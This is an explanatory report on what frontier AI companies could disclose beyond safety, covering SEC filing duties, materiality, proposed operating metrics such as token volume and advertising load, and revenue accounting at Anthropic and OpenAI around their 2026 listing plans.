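# What AI companies should disclose beyond safety, and how auditors, regulators and investors can use it

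## Company disclosure and where AI developers stand

Corporate disclosure is information that a company releases to people outside it, including shareholders, lenders, customers and regulators. Some of it is voluntary, like a press release about a new product, and the law requires the rest. In the United States, the heaviest requirements fall on companies that sell shares or bonds to the public, which must publish accounts and describe their business on a fixed timetable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, enforces these rules.

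Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, have only partly come under this system. For most of their history, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private and chose what to publish about their revenue, users and computing costs. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been publicly listed for many years, but they report AI as one part of much larger businesses. Two very large share offerings in 2026 changed what Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, must disclose.

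Disclosure rules exist because managers know much more about a company than outsiders do. An AI developer's managers can look up how many people used a chatbot yesterday, which customers have cut their spending, and how many tokens each model processed (a token is a small piece of text or other data, usually the unit of billing). Outsiders have the price list, press releases and the occasional leak. Managers can therefore choose which numbers to release and when, and they tend to pick flattering ones. Outsiders know this and discount every company's numbers, including honest ones, so a well-run company has trouble proving that it is well run. Required disclosure is a fairly blunt remedy that makes every company report the same items at the same intervals, with penalties for getting them wrong.

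### What a listed company must file

According to *Public Companies*, an SEC guide for investors, a company takes on these duties when it sells securities to the public, when its investor base passes a certain size, or when it registers by choice. It usually starts by filing a registration statement on Form S-1 before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Most of the form is the prospectus, which goes to buyers and covers the business, its risks and its accounts. The SEC notes that the company must also add any other information needed to keep its disclosures from being misleading. This requirement matters for AI companies because Form S-1 has no line for tokens processed or weekly users. A company that promotes its user growth may still have to give readers the information they need to understand that claim.

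After the offering, a company must file regular reports. The annual report, Form 10-K, contains audited financial statements and a discussion of the year's results. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, covers each of the first three quarters with unaudited statements and compares them with the same periods a year earlier. The SEC sets deadlines by company size. Companies in the top class, at $700 million or more, have 60 days after the year's end to file the 10-K and 40 days after the quarter's end to file the 10-Q, while the smallest have 90 and 45. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify both reports. The statements follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the common US accounting rules. The auditor's opinion covers the annual statements but normally not operating metrics, even when they appear in the same report. These are figures a company uses to run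 its business that are not lines in its accounts, such as active users.

Companies report sudden events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The triggers listed in the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) include a change of auditor, the departure of a director or senior officer, and the signing or ending of an important contract, of which the company must also file a copy. There is an exception for contracts made in the ordinary course of business, which could be a large one for AI developers. *How to Read an 8-K*, a bulletin from the SEC's investor education office, explains that a retailer with a chain of stores generally doesn't have to report leasing one more. A developer that already rents computing capacity from several suppliers could argue the same about its next contract, though the argument gets harder to make as the sums grow. Companies must report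 material new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations under separate items on the form.

Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), a listed company that gives important information to analysts or other market professionals must generally give it to the public at the same time.

Quarterly reporting may become optional. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their 10-Qs with one half-yearly report, Form 10-S, due 40 or 45 days after the first half of the year (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*). It was still a proposal in late November, when four Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Less frequent reporting seems to matter more for AI developers than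 for most companies, because their prices, products and computing commitments can change a great deal in six months.

### What counts as material

Much of this depends on what counts as "material". The working definition comes from the 1976 Supreme Court case *TSC Industries v. Northway*. A shareholder complained that a proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders when it asks for their vote, had left out facts about how much influence the buyer in a proposed deal already had over the company. A lower court had treated any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important as material. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would overwhelm shareholders with trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Put another way, the missing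 fact would have to significantly change the total mix of information that shareholders had. *How to Read an 8-K* gives investors much the same test, applied to the decision to invest rather than the vote.

The test depends on the size of the company. A computing contract worth $2 billion could decide whether a young developer survives but might be routine for Microsoft, so the same fact can require disclosure at one company and not at the other. Harm to workers, users or the public counts only as far as a reasonable investor would care about it, perhaps because of a lawsuit or lost customers. The company and its lawyers first decide whether to disclose, and SEC staff or the courts may review that decision later.

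A company can also leave a material fact unpublished for some time, because US securities law does not generally require companies to announce material facts as soon as they arise. A company must disclose a material fact when a form requires it, when the company is trading in its own shares, or when silence would make an earlier statement misleading. A figure missing from an AI company's filings may therefore still be large.

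### What a private company may keep to itself

A private company has to disclose almost none of this publicly. It need not publish accounts, name its large customers, file its contracts or announce that its auditor has resigned. Its investors usually negotiate to receive figures, but under confidentiality terms and in whatever format the two sides agreed. Regulation FD does not apply either, so a private company can brief one fund in detail and tell everybody else nothing. It can also publish a single favorable number, such as last month's revenue multiplied by twelve, without the accounts needed to check it.

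Fraud law still applies to unlisted companies, so one that lies to people buying its shares breaks the law. But fraud law doesn't require these companies to publish figures, so outsiders have to rely on leaks, the companies' own announcements and the filings of listed partners. For example, Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, has had to include its share of OpenAI's losses in its own accounts.

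A company that plans to list its shares can send the SEC a draft registration statement for the staff to review privately. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, it must promise to file the statement and the earlier drafts publicly at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. The staff may therefore study the company's detailed accounts for months before the public sees them, and the public may never see them if the company drops its plan to list.

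### The idea of disclosure beyond safety

AI developers already publish a good deal about the safety of their models. They issue safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them; model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results; and reports of serious incidents. They do this partly by custom and partly because recent laws require it of the larger developers. But even a long model card may leave out business and operating information, such as whether the company makes money, how many people use the model each day, or how much the company has promised to pay for computing capacity.

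The proposal that AI companies report regularly on how they operate comes largely from Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, O'Reilly (2023) complained that AI disclosures were haphazard, appearing in research papers, on earnings calls or through whistleblowers, and could not be compared from year to year. He modeled his remedy on accounting, which merchants developed for their own use long before any government required it, and argued that regulators should start with the measurements AI companies already rely on. The companies would agree on a set of operating metrics and report them regularly to regulators and the public, and regulators would later make the best of these practices compulsory. An independent body would write the standards, an agency like the SEC would enforce them, and auditors would check the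 reports. O'Reilly wanted the duty to report to reach much smaller companies than financial reporting does. He also feared that without such detail, regulators would write rules that sound plausible but do not work.

Most of the 2023 essay is about safety. The metrics O'Reilly had in mind were largely those companies use to test models, filter their output and prevent misuse. The wider version of the idea came with the AI Disclosures Project, which the Social Science Research Council, a US research organization, launched in July 2024 under O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss. The project argues that existing AI governance concentrates on what models can do and who might abuse them, with too little attention to risks that come from competition for market share and profit. A company may rush a product out to gain scale, exploit customers once it has them, or identify a danger and then spend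 too little on it. On this view, outsiders who want to anticipate harm need to know something about the business as well as the model. The project's stated aim is a disclosure and auditing framework that could become the basis for "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", a name that deliberately echoes GAAP.

In one of the project's first essays, reposted in *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025), O'Reilly asked companies to share good practice "in every aspect of business operations", including how they win and serve customers. He accepted that some metrics would remain trade secrets and that others might go only to auditors. According to the foreword to the reposted essay, the project struggled to find a standard language for such a young technology and "didn't get very far initially". It then turned to the logs and dashboards that technology companies already keep for internal use, and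 to technical protocols with disclosure built in. In Tech Policy Press in October 2025, the project's leaders also asked the SEC to specify what counts as material in AI under securities law. Their examples included major outages, systemic model failures and the loss of access to an essential outside model.

So the project made the argument and named the goal, but it didn't provide a standard that a company could follow. The most detailed business disclosures to date came from two developers that decided to sell shares and had to comply with ordinary securities law.

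### Who reports what in December 2026

| Company | Legal status | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Listed on Nasdaq since 12 June 2026 | Prospectus and continuing SEC reports, with AI as one of three businesses |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Prospectus now; annual, quarterly and current reports to follow |
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft S-1 with the SEC since June 2026 | Its own announcements, leaks and partners' filings |
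| Alphabet (Google), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Listed for many years | Full SEC reports, with AI inside larger businesses |

SpaceX went public first. It had bought xAI in February 2026, acquiring its data centers, its Grok models and the social network X, according to The Nightly's *SpaceX IPO* (2026). The offering in June raised about $75 billion at $135 a share, and the stock closed its first day up 19%, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, Michigan Public (2026) reported. PitchBook (2026) called SpaceX's S-1 filing the clearest financial picture of xAI to date. But buyers of SpaceX shares get three businesses in one, and the prospectus shows them performing very differently, according to the Miami Herald's *Franklin Templeton CEO sends strong message on SpaceX*.

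Anthropic is the simpler case, a listed company whose main business is frontier AI. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), it disclosed on 1 June that it was moving toward a listing. The SEC declared its registration effective on 18 November, and that day Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. Nearly all were new shares sold by the company. Trading began on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT, and Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, ranked the offering as the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's. If Anthropic's fiscal year follows the calendar, its first 10-K will be due in early 2027. Outsiders can check its revenue and computing commitments against the prospectus, but they will need a few rounds of reports to see how consistently it defines them.

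OpenAI remains private. On 8 June it announced that it had submitted a draft S-1, a week after Anthropic had done the same (Law360, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*). It made the announcement because it expected a leak, and it had not settled on timing (Telecompaper, *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for* gave its valuation as $852 billion. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the present an "ill-advised moment to go public", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported the delay. There was no visible change by 19 November, when an analyst in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why OpenAI's IPO Is Likely Slipping Into 2027* (2026) was still advising the company to wait. OpenAI therefore has no 10-K, and its draft accounts are with SEC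 staff.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon file long reports that include everything the law requires, but a reader can still be unable to tell what their AI earns or costs. Accounting rules have companies report results by the segments that top managers use to run the business, and those segments need not separate AI from other products. Amazon reports its cloud business as one segment, which combines revenue from renting out AI models with revenue from storage and databases. Alphabet has put the cost of developing its general AI models in a company-wide line, "Alphabet-level activities", together with various corporate costs. Requiring companies to disclose what is material does not help much, because an AI product that would be Anthropic's entire business can be too small to need separate mention at a company the size of Alphabet. SpaceX's reporting could become similarly unclear if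 it ever reorganizes its three businesses.

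## Choosing what to disclose, and to whom

With no agreed standard to follow, whoever prepares a disclosure has to choose the figures. A sensible order of work is:

1. Name a reader and a decision that this reader has to make.
2. List the figures that the company's managers already use.
3. Put each figure through the same tests.
4. Choose a channel for each figure that passes: the public, a regulator in confidence, or an auditor.

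A company should identify its readers before it chooses which figures to disclose, because if it starts with the figures it likes, it can always find readers for them afterwards. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, the form for reporting major events as they happen. About two-thirds of the filings were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news.

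### The reader and the decision

*AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is a July draft from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups. It rates how useful eight kinds of report are to six kinds of reader. It rates SEC filings as a main source for investors, regulators and insurers but of limited use to safety researchers and business customers. It rates incident reports as of limited use to investors but very useful to everyone else except civil society groups. These ratings are general judgments, not survey results, but they suggest that no single report will serve every reader.

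"Investors" is still too broad. A lender mostly wants to know whether the company can make its payments, while a shareholder cares more about growth. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies for investors, gives a more exact example. In June its analysts gave Anthropic a score of 8.2 out of 10 across five dimensions, including revenue quality, capital efficiency and independence in computing. Three of the five depended on disclosures that Anthropic had not yet made, and the analysts expected its S-1 to move the score to between 7.5 and 8.8. That range roughly shows how much the missing figures mattered to someone using the score. They could change the decision of a fund that requires at least an 8, but not of one willing to buy at 7.5.

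The reader may also be able to get a figure elsewhere. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI systems, asks companies to survey staff and test their models. It leaves other items, such as the number of researchers and how companies divide their computing capacity, for outsiders to estimate from public sources.

### Investor materiality and impact materiality

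Which kind of materiality applies depends largely on who the disclosure is for. The alternative to the investor test is impact materiality, which covers effects on people, society or the environment, whether or not they affect the company's finances. Suppose a new data center raises electricity bills in a nearby town by 10%. The residents would want to know, but the total increase could be trivial for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Under the investor test, the company could leave the increase out unless it expected consequences for itself, such as the town refusing it a building permit.

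Existing reporting standards differ in which of these tests they use. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) writes for investors and uses the financial test. The Global Reporting Initiative uses the impact test, and the European Union's sustainability standards use both. None of the three has a standard specifically for AI, according to Partnership on AI. The organization argues in *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* that companies don't need a new standard, only guidance on applying the existing ones.

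Its draft supplies that guidance in four parts:

- Governance covers who on the board and in management is responsible for AI.
- Strategy covers what AI does to the company's business model and finances, what it does to other people and the environment, and what the affected groups think.
- Risk management covers how the company finds, ranks and handles problems. The draft includes impacts and opportunities here too.
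- Metrics and targets cover the numbers by which the company follows its own progress.

Strauss and colleagues trace this structure to climate reporting, where an international task force developed it before the ISSB adopted it for wider use. It works well for describing responsibilities and processes but is much less helpful for choosing figures. The draft suggests measuring things like revenue growth from AI, operating costs, safety incidents and job quality, but it defines none of them and leaves the choice to the company's "best efforts and expert judgment". Two developers could follow it and still publish numbers that nobody could compare. Some of its questions are more specific, such as what percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses like defense, hiring decisions or mental health advice.

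The most direct complaint about the investor test came four days after Anthropic filed its S-1, in Chakravorti's (2026) *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, noted that risk warnings made up about 30% of the filing. They mentioned job losses, rogue AI agents and catastrophe only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of people losing their skills. He proposed that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the risks to everyone else.

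Anthropic is more vulnerable to this criticism than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it acknowledges a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti's examples are less convincing. They include a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, a Polish doctor whose skills declined and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content, and none of these cases seems to involve Anthropic's products. A company can report on harms linked to its own models and suppliers, but it can hardly account for the whole industry.

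Chakravorti and Partnership on AI both add that harm to the public tends to reach shareholders eventually. When it does, the investor test already covers the harm, provided managers look far enough ahead. The impact test makes a difference when the harm falls on other people and doesn't reach shareholders. US securities law gives outsiders little leverage in those cases, and Strauss and colleagues start from the investor test partly because courts, legislators and investors already understand it. For a developer listed in the United States, the practical answer is probably to apply the investor test to SEC filings and the impact test to a separate public report.

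### The figures managers already use

The second step follows O'Reilly's advice, in *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, to start from companies' own measurements rather than a "random grab-bag" of measures invented by outsiders. Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues (2023) made a similar proposal in *Regulating Big Tech* for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, whose annual reports gave little information about their free services and user numbers.

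Accounting already works this way in segment reporting, where companies break down their results by the business lines their managers use. KPMG's *Segment reporting (post ASU 2023-07)* (2025) describes four steps. First, the company identifies its "chief operating decision maker", the person or group that allocates resources and judges performance, often the chief executive. Second, it identifies the business lines whose results this person or group reviews, combining similar ones where the rules allow. Third, it works out which ones it must report separately. Fourth, it discloses the required information for each.

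For fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2023, the rule requires companies to give more detail on each segment's expenses, according to BDO's *Segment Reporting Under ASC 280*. BDO's *FASB Updates Segment Reporting Disclosures* adds that this applies even to a company with only one segment, which matters for a developer that runs as a single business. Deloitte's *4.2 General Information* states that companies must also give the decision maker's title and explain how that person uses the reported profit figure.

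This approach is attractive for AI because the company already has the information, and its managers rely on it, so they have a good reason to keep it accurate. *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025), from the AI Disclosures Project, applies the same logic to operating metrics. If Anthropic's managers use certain usage figures to decide how much to spend on Claude Code, its programming product, shareholders should see those figures too.

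However, CAalley's *FASB Approves New Requirements for Disclosure of Big Expenses by Segment* reports that a business that doesn't share the expense data with its top executives need not disclose it to investors, and only has to say that the executives don't receive it. A similar rule for operating metrics would let a company avoid publishing a number by keeping it out of the chief executive's reports. A company would be foolish to do this with something as basic as sales volume, but it might be tempted to do it with user complaints. The management approach also does little to make disclosures comparable, because managers at different companies track different things.

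The project published its wishlist in December 2025, when Anthropic was still private. The list covers much more than operating metrics:

| Subject | What the project wanted Anthropic to disclose |
|---|---|
| Finances and ownership | Three years of audited income and cash flow statements; shareholders with more than 5% |
| Partnerships | Cloud providers' stakes, spending commitments, revenue sharing and exclusivity terms |
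| Training data | Settlement terms, pending lawsuits and their likely cost |
| Usage | Monthly active API users and business customers; API calls and their growth; use by model and region; apps built on Claude |
| Safety and performance | Refusal rates, attempts to get around safety limits, harmful outputs, benchmark results and uptime |
| Monetization | What Anthropic trains its models to optimize for, and how it earns money from users and partners, directly or indirectly |

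An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model, and Claude is Anthropic's family of models. The project thought existing SEC rules already covered most of the first three rows. The other three would need clearer guidance or voluntary disclosure by the company. The list includes API calls but not token volume. A call can involve ten tokens or a million, and by November 2026 the project's leaders were asking for token volume.

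### Six tests for each figure

No authority has set tests for AI operating metrics, but six questions seem enough to sort most candidates.

The first test is whether the figure would change a reader's decision. If the reader would act the same way at any plausible value, the company can leave it out. Partnership on AI advises companies to omit immaterial items even when a reporting standard lists them, because they make the important ones harder to find. The number of apps built on Claude may not pass this test, since thousands of them could have no users.

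Reporting information adds less cost if the company already tracks it, although KPMG warns that even segment reporting, which uses existing information, can take a great deal of effort. Internal tracking can also have legal consequences. The law firm Troutman advises companies that buy AI services to consider whether the token use they monitor internally is a key performance indicator that they must disclose. This question seems even more relevant to companies that sell tokens.

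A third consideration is whether companies can define the figure in the same way. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points to oil and gas producers, which must report their output, average prices and average production costs to the SEC under common definitions. AI has no such definitions yet. A figure can still be useful without them if the company publishes its own definition and keeps to it, because readers can then compare one year with the next.

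Someone also has to be able to check the disclosure. Anything that leads to an invoice is fairly easy to check, and customers can measure uptime themselves. A statement about what a model's training optimizes for is hard to check, because training combines many objectives and there is no record that totals them.

Some figures are easy to game. A company can change its refusal rate in an afternoon by adjusting a filter, and the new rate may be better or worse for users. Counts of attempted misuse are hard to compare because the company that monitors most carefully will find the most attempts, and would therefore look worst in a simple ranking.

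The last question is how publication would harm the company. It can do real harm by giving competitors useful information or by exposing the company to lawsuits. Chakravorti noticed that Anthropic warned investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Embarrassment alone is a poor reason for secrecy. Still, companies have little to gain at present from volunteering bad news. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most don't publicly acknowledge any such risks. It concludes that companies that do acknowledge them get little credit and may attract criticism. Much of this disadvantage comes from going first and would shrink if competitors published the same figures.

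A figure that wouldn't change anyone's decision should be ruled out immediately. One that is hard to define, hard to check or easy to game needs a better definition or an auditor. Only serious drawbacks to publication justify keeping a useful, reliable figure from the public.

### Three channels

Public disclosure suits figures that many people need and that competitors could do little with. It lets anyone compare the figures with other evidence. O'Reilly suspects that scrutiny by investors would provide far more oversight than a central AI auditing agency could. But publication does not reliably change behavior. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on outside audits of AI, cites one study in which publishing food inspection results improved businesses' compliance with safety rules, and others that found similar schemes ineffective.

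A confidential report to a regulator suits figures that a public body needs from several companies but that would help competitors or attackers if published. The regulator can publish an industry total and keep each company's figures private. This works only if the regulator can protect the data, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) treats protection from hostile actors as critical to any reporting scheme. The regulator also needs staff who can use the data.

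The rules should say how long confidentiality lasts. An early draft of SpaceX's S-1 put the cost of building its first two Colossus II computing clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, but the company removed the figure from the public version. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that analysts found it in the draft, which they could read because drafts lose their confidentiality before a listing. It is unclear why SpaceX removed the figure. Deep Quarry, a newsletter that compares draft and final filings, cautions that investors generally can't tell whether the SEC prompted a change until the SEC's letters to the company become public.

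The third channel is an auditor who sees the records and publishes only a conclusion. This suits figures with sensitive details when readers mainly need to know whether the company followed a stated method. *Outsider Oversight* describes limited disclosure of audit results as a compromise between protecting business secrets and holding companies to account, and also discusses sending results directly to regulators. However, readers get no number to put in a model, and they depend on an auditor whom the company usually pays.

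A company can also disclose the same figure in different levels of detail, for example by publishing a total, giving the regulator a breakdown and letting the auditor see the calculations.

### Three figures put through the tests

Token volume is the number of tokens a company's models process. Cost per training run is what the company spends to train one model, and ad load is how often users see ads. The December 2025 wishlist listed ad load and training-run efficiency as typical operating metrics.

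| Test | Token volume | Cost per training run | Advertising load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a decision? | Yes, for investors | Yes, for investors and some regulators | Yes, for investors, users and consumer regulators |
| Already tracked? | Yes, for billing | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Same definition everywhere? | Not yet | No | Not yet, but fairly easy to fix |
| Checkable? | Yes, for paid use | Only from internal records | Yes, and partly from outside |
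| Hard to game? | Fairly, if free use is separate | No | Fairly, with a fixed unit |
| Cost of publication | Moderate | High | Low for an average |
| Best channel | Public | Auditor | Public average, details to a regulator |

Token volume belongs in public filings because investors need it to judge whether expensive computing capacity will earn a return. Strauss and O'Reilly found no token volumes, revenue per token or cost per token in Anthropic's S-1. If the total were published, anyone could divide revenue by tokens and compare the result with the price list, which would reveal something about discounts but not an individual customer's terms.

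Published token totals are comparable over time only if the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, stays the same. According to Anthropic's pricing page, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the tokenizer for newer Claude models produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. If the price per token doesn't change, a customer who sends the same documents pays about 30% more. The published total would also rise, making a price increase look like growth in use. A company that changes its tokenizer should therefore report volume under both the old and new tokenizers for a while.

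Cost per training run would be a poor disclosure even if secrecy were not a concern, because companies can define it differently. One might count only the final run, while another adds failed runs, earlier experiments and researchers' pay. When several projects share a cluster, managers can make a model look cheap by assigning some of its costs to general research.

An accurate figure for the cost of a training run could also help competitors estimate how efficiently the developer trains its models. The SpaceX case is the nearest parallel, though it concerns building costs. The analysts combined the deleted figure with Anthropic's published rent of $1.25 billion a month and calculated that SpaceX could recover its spending in less than a month. An auditor could check the cost calculation privately while the company publishes its total spending on research computing, which is easier to define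 and probably more useful to shareholders. A regulator with a specific need for the cost of each run could get it in confidence.

Keeping advertising load secret protects a company less, because outsiders can already estimate it. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported data on US desktop users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. *26% ответов ChatGPT содержат рекламу* (2026), from the Russian trade outlet Sostav, put the share of ChatGPT answers with ads at 26%. These figures are compatible because the first covers conversations on a single subject and the second covers answers, but a company disclosing its advertising load would have to specify the unit. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced $1 billion in annualized advertising revenue and tens of thousands of advertisers, but users can't work out from either figure how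 often ads appear.

OpenAI could publish an average with little harm to its business, but a breakdown by subject and type of user is more sensitive. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads on the free and low-cost versions. A consumer protection agency might ask whether teenagers or people discussing debt and illness see them, and it would need complete data to answer properly. Publishing that data would show competitors which subjects bring in the most money, so a confidential report to the agency would be better.

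## Revenue, customers and profit

Accounting rules already define revenue and profit, so these figures should be easier to disclose than token volume or advertising load. But the same accounts can produce very different headlines, as Anthropic's did for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. From the same filing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported an adjusted operating margin of 10% (a profit of about $1.6 billion), an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. All four figures can be correct because each leaves out different things.

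### Gross and net revenue

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider's marketplace. The provider bills the customer, keeps a cut and passes the rest to the developer. The developer reports either the customer's full payment as revenue, with the cut as an expense (gross revenue), or only the part it receives (net revenue).

Under US accounting rules, a company must report the gross amount if it is the "principal" in the sale, meaning it controls the service before the customer gets it. An "agent", which arranges for someone else to provide the service, must report only its own share. Control is hard to observe when a model produces and delivers its answer in the same moment, so accountants look at who is responsible for delivering the service, who sets the price and who loses money if capacity bought in advance goes unsold. Who collects the payment matters little. A developer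 that sets its own prices and is responsible to the customer when the model fails has a good claim to be the principal, even if Amazon sends the bill. If the cloud provider sells the model as its own service at its own price and pays the developer a share, the provider is probably the principal.

Suppose a customer pays $100 through a marketplace, the cloud provider keeps $20, and the computing costs $50:

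| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud provider's cut | $20 | Already deducted |
| Computing cost | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit margin | 30% | 37.5% |

The developer makes $30 either way, but the gross method makes it look 25% larger and less profitable relative to revenue. Its gross margin, which deducts only the direct cost of providing the service, can nevertheless be higher under the gross method. If the developer counts the cloud provider's cut as a marketing expense, its gross margin is 50% under that method and 37.5% under the net method. An investor comparing two identical businesses that use different methods could therefore prefer either one, depending on which margin they looked at.

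Anthropic uses the gross method and treats Amazon's and Google's cut of sales as a marketing expense, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which relays Reuters' reporting on a confidential draft of the prospectus. About $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or 47% of its revenue, went through the two companies, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid them about $351 million for this, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. The net method would have reduced Anthropic's 2025 revenue by roughly 8%, from $4.59 billion to about $4.23 billion.

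Reuters had reported in June that OpenAI was telling investors and staff that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it was the principal and was following established rules. OpenAI's figure is far too high for 2025, when the fees totaled $351 million, but plausible for 2026. If the fees are still about 8% of revenue, they came to about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of the year. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that the SEC's review would focus on this choice of method.

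### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. The next month, Mills (2026) put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure counted certain partner sales in full, whereas OpenAI normally records only its own share of them. That figure came from information OpenAI had given investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. According to Mills, both companies comply with GAAP.

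AI stocks fell on news of the correction, as Wheatley reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* explains that investors treat annualized revenue as the clearest signal of demand at the two companies. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

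Switching accounting methods changes Anthropic's 2025 revenue by about 8%, but it raises OpenAI's by 40%, or $20 billion, to $70 billion. If OpenAI's partners kept 16% of each sale, as Anthropic's did, they would need to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's services a year to account for that difference, which is more than the full $70 billion. Even if all $70 billion had come through partners, they would have to be keeping 29%. OpenAI's partners therefore seem to keep a much larger share of each sale, which makes OpenAI look more like a supplier collecting a royalty than a seller paying a commission. This would support OpenAI's use of the net method. It would also make the $70 billion a poor comparison with Anthropic's revenue, because the accounting rules might not have let OpenAI report that amount.

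OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion by giving investors both totals and the $20 billion that its partners keep.

### Run-rate revenue

Both of OpenAI's figures were also run rates. Run-rate revenue, or annualized revenue, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. No accounting rule defines it, and for a fast-growing company it can be far higher than the company's revenue in any year so far.

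Suppose a company's monthly revenue has grown 10% a month for a year and has just reached $4 billion. Its run rate is 12 × $4 billion, or $48 billion. But its revenue over the past twelve months is only about $30 billion, because the earlier months were smaller. It took in $3.6 billion the month before, $3.3 billion the month before that, and about $1.4 billion in the first month of the year. Annualizing the latest quarter instead of the latest month gives a run rate of about $44 billion. The run rate is also a poor forecast of next year's revenue, which will be $48 billion only if growth stops immediately, and about $94 billion if it continues at 10% a month.

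Anthropic's filings show a similar gap between run rate and revenue. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that on 2 November the company had not yet filled in its run rate for the end of October. Nine days later, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that a new filing gave the figure as $81 billion, with a warning that growth might slow sharply. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualised. Revenue for the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, less than half of the run rate.

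A run rate also assumes that customers will keep spending, which is fairly safe for subscribers but less so for customers who pay by use. 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026) put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $3.8 billion from usage and $789 million from subscriptions. Usage still made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, less than its second-quarter revenue. It has been offering discounts to large customers that commit to minimum spending over several years.

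A company that publishes a run rate should separate the effect of price changes from that of changes in use. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, though revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

### Large customers and retention

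US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, according to 龙. Anthropic warned that most of its large customers had no long-term contract.

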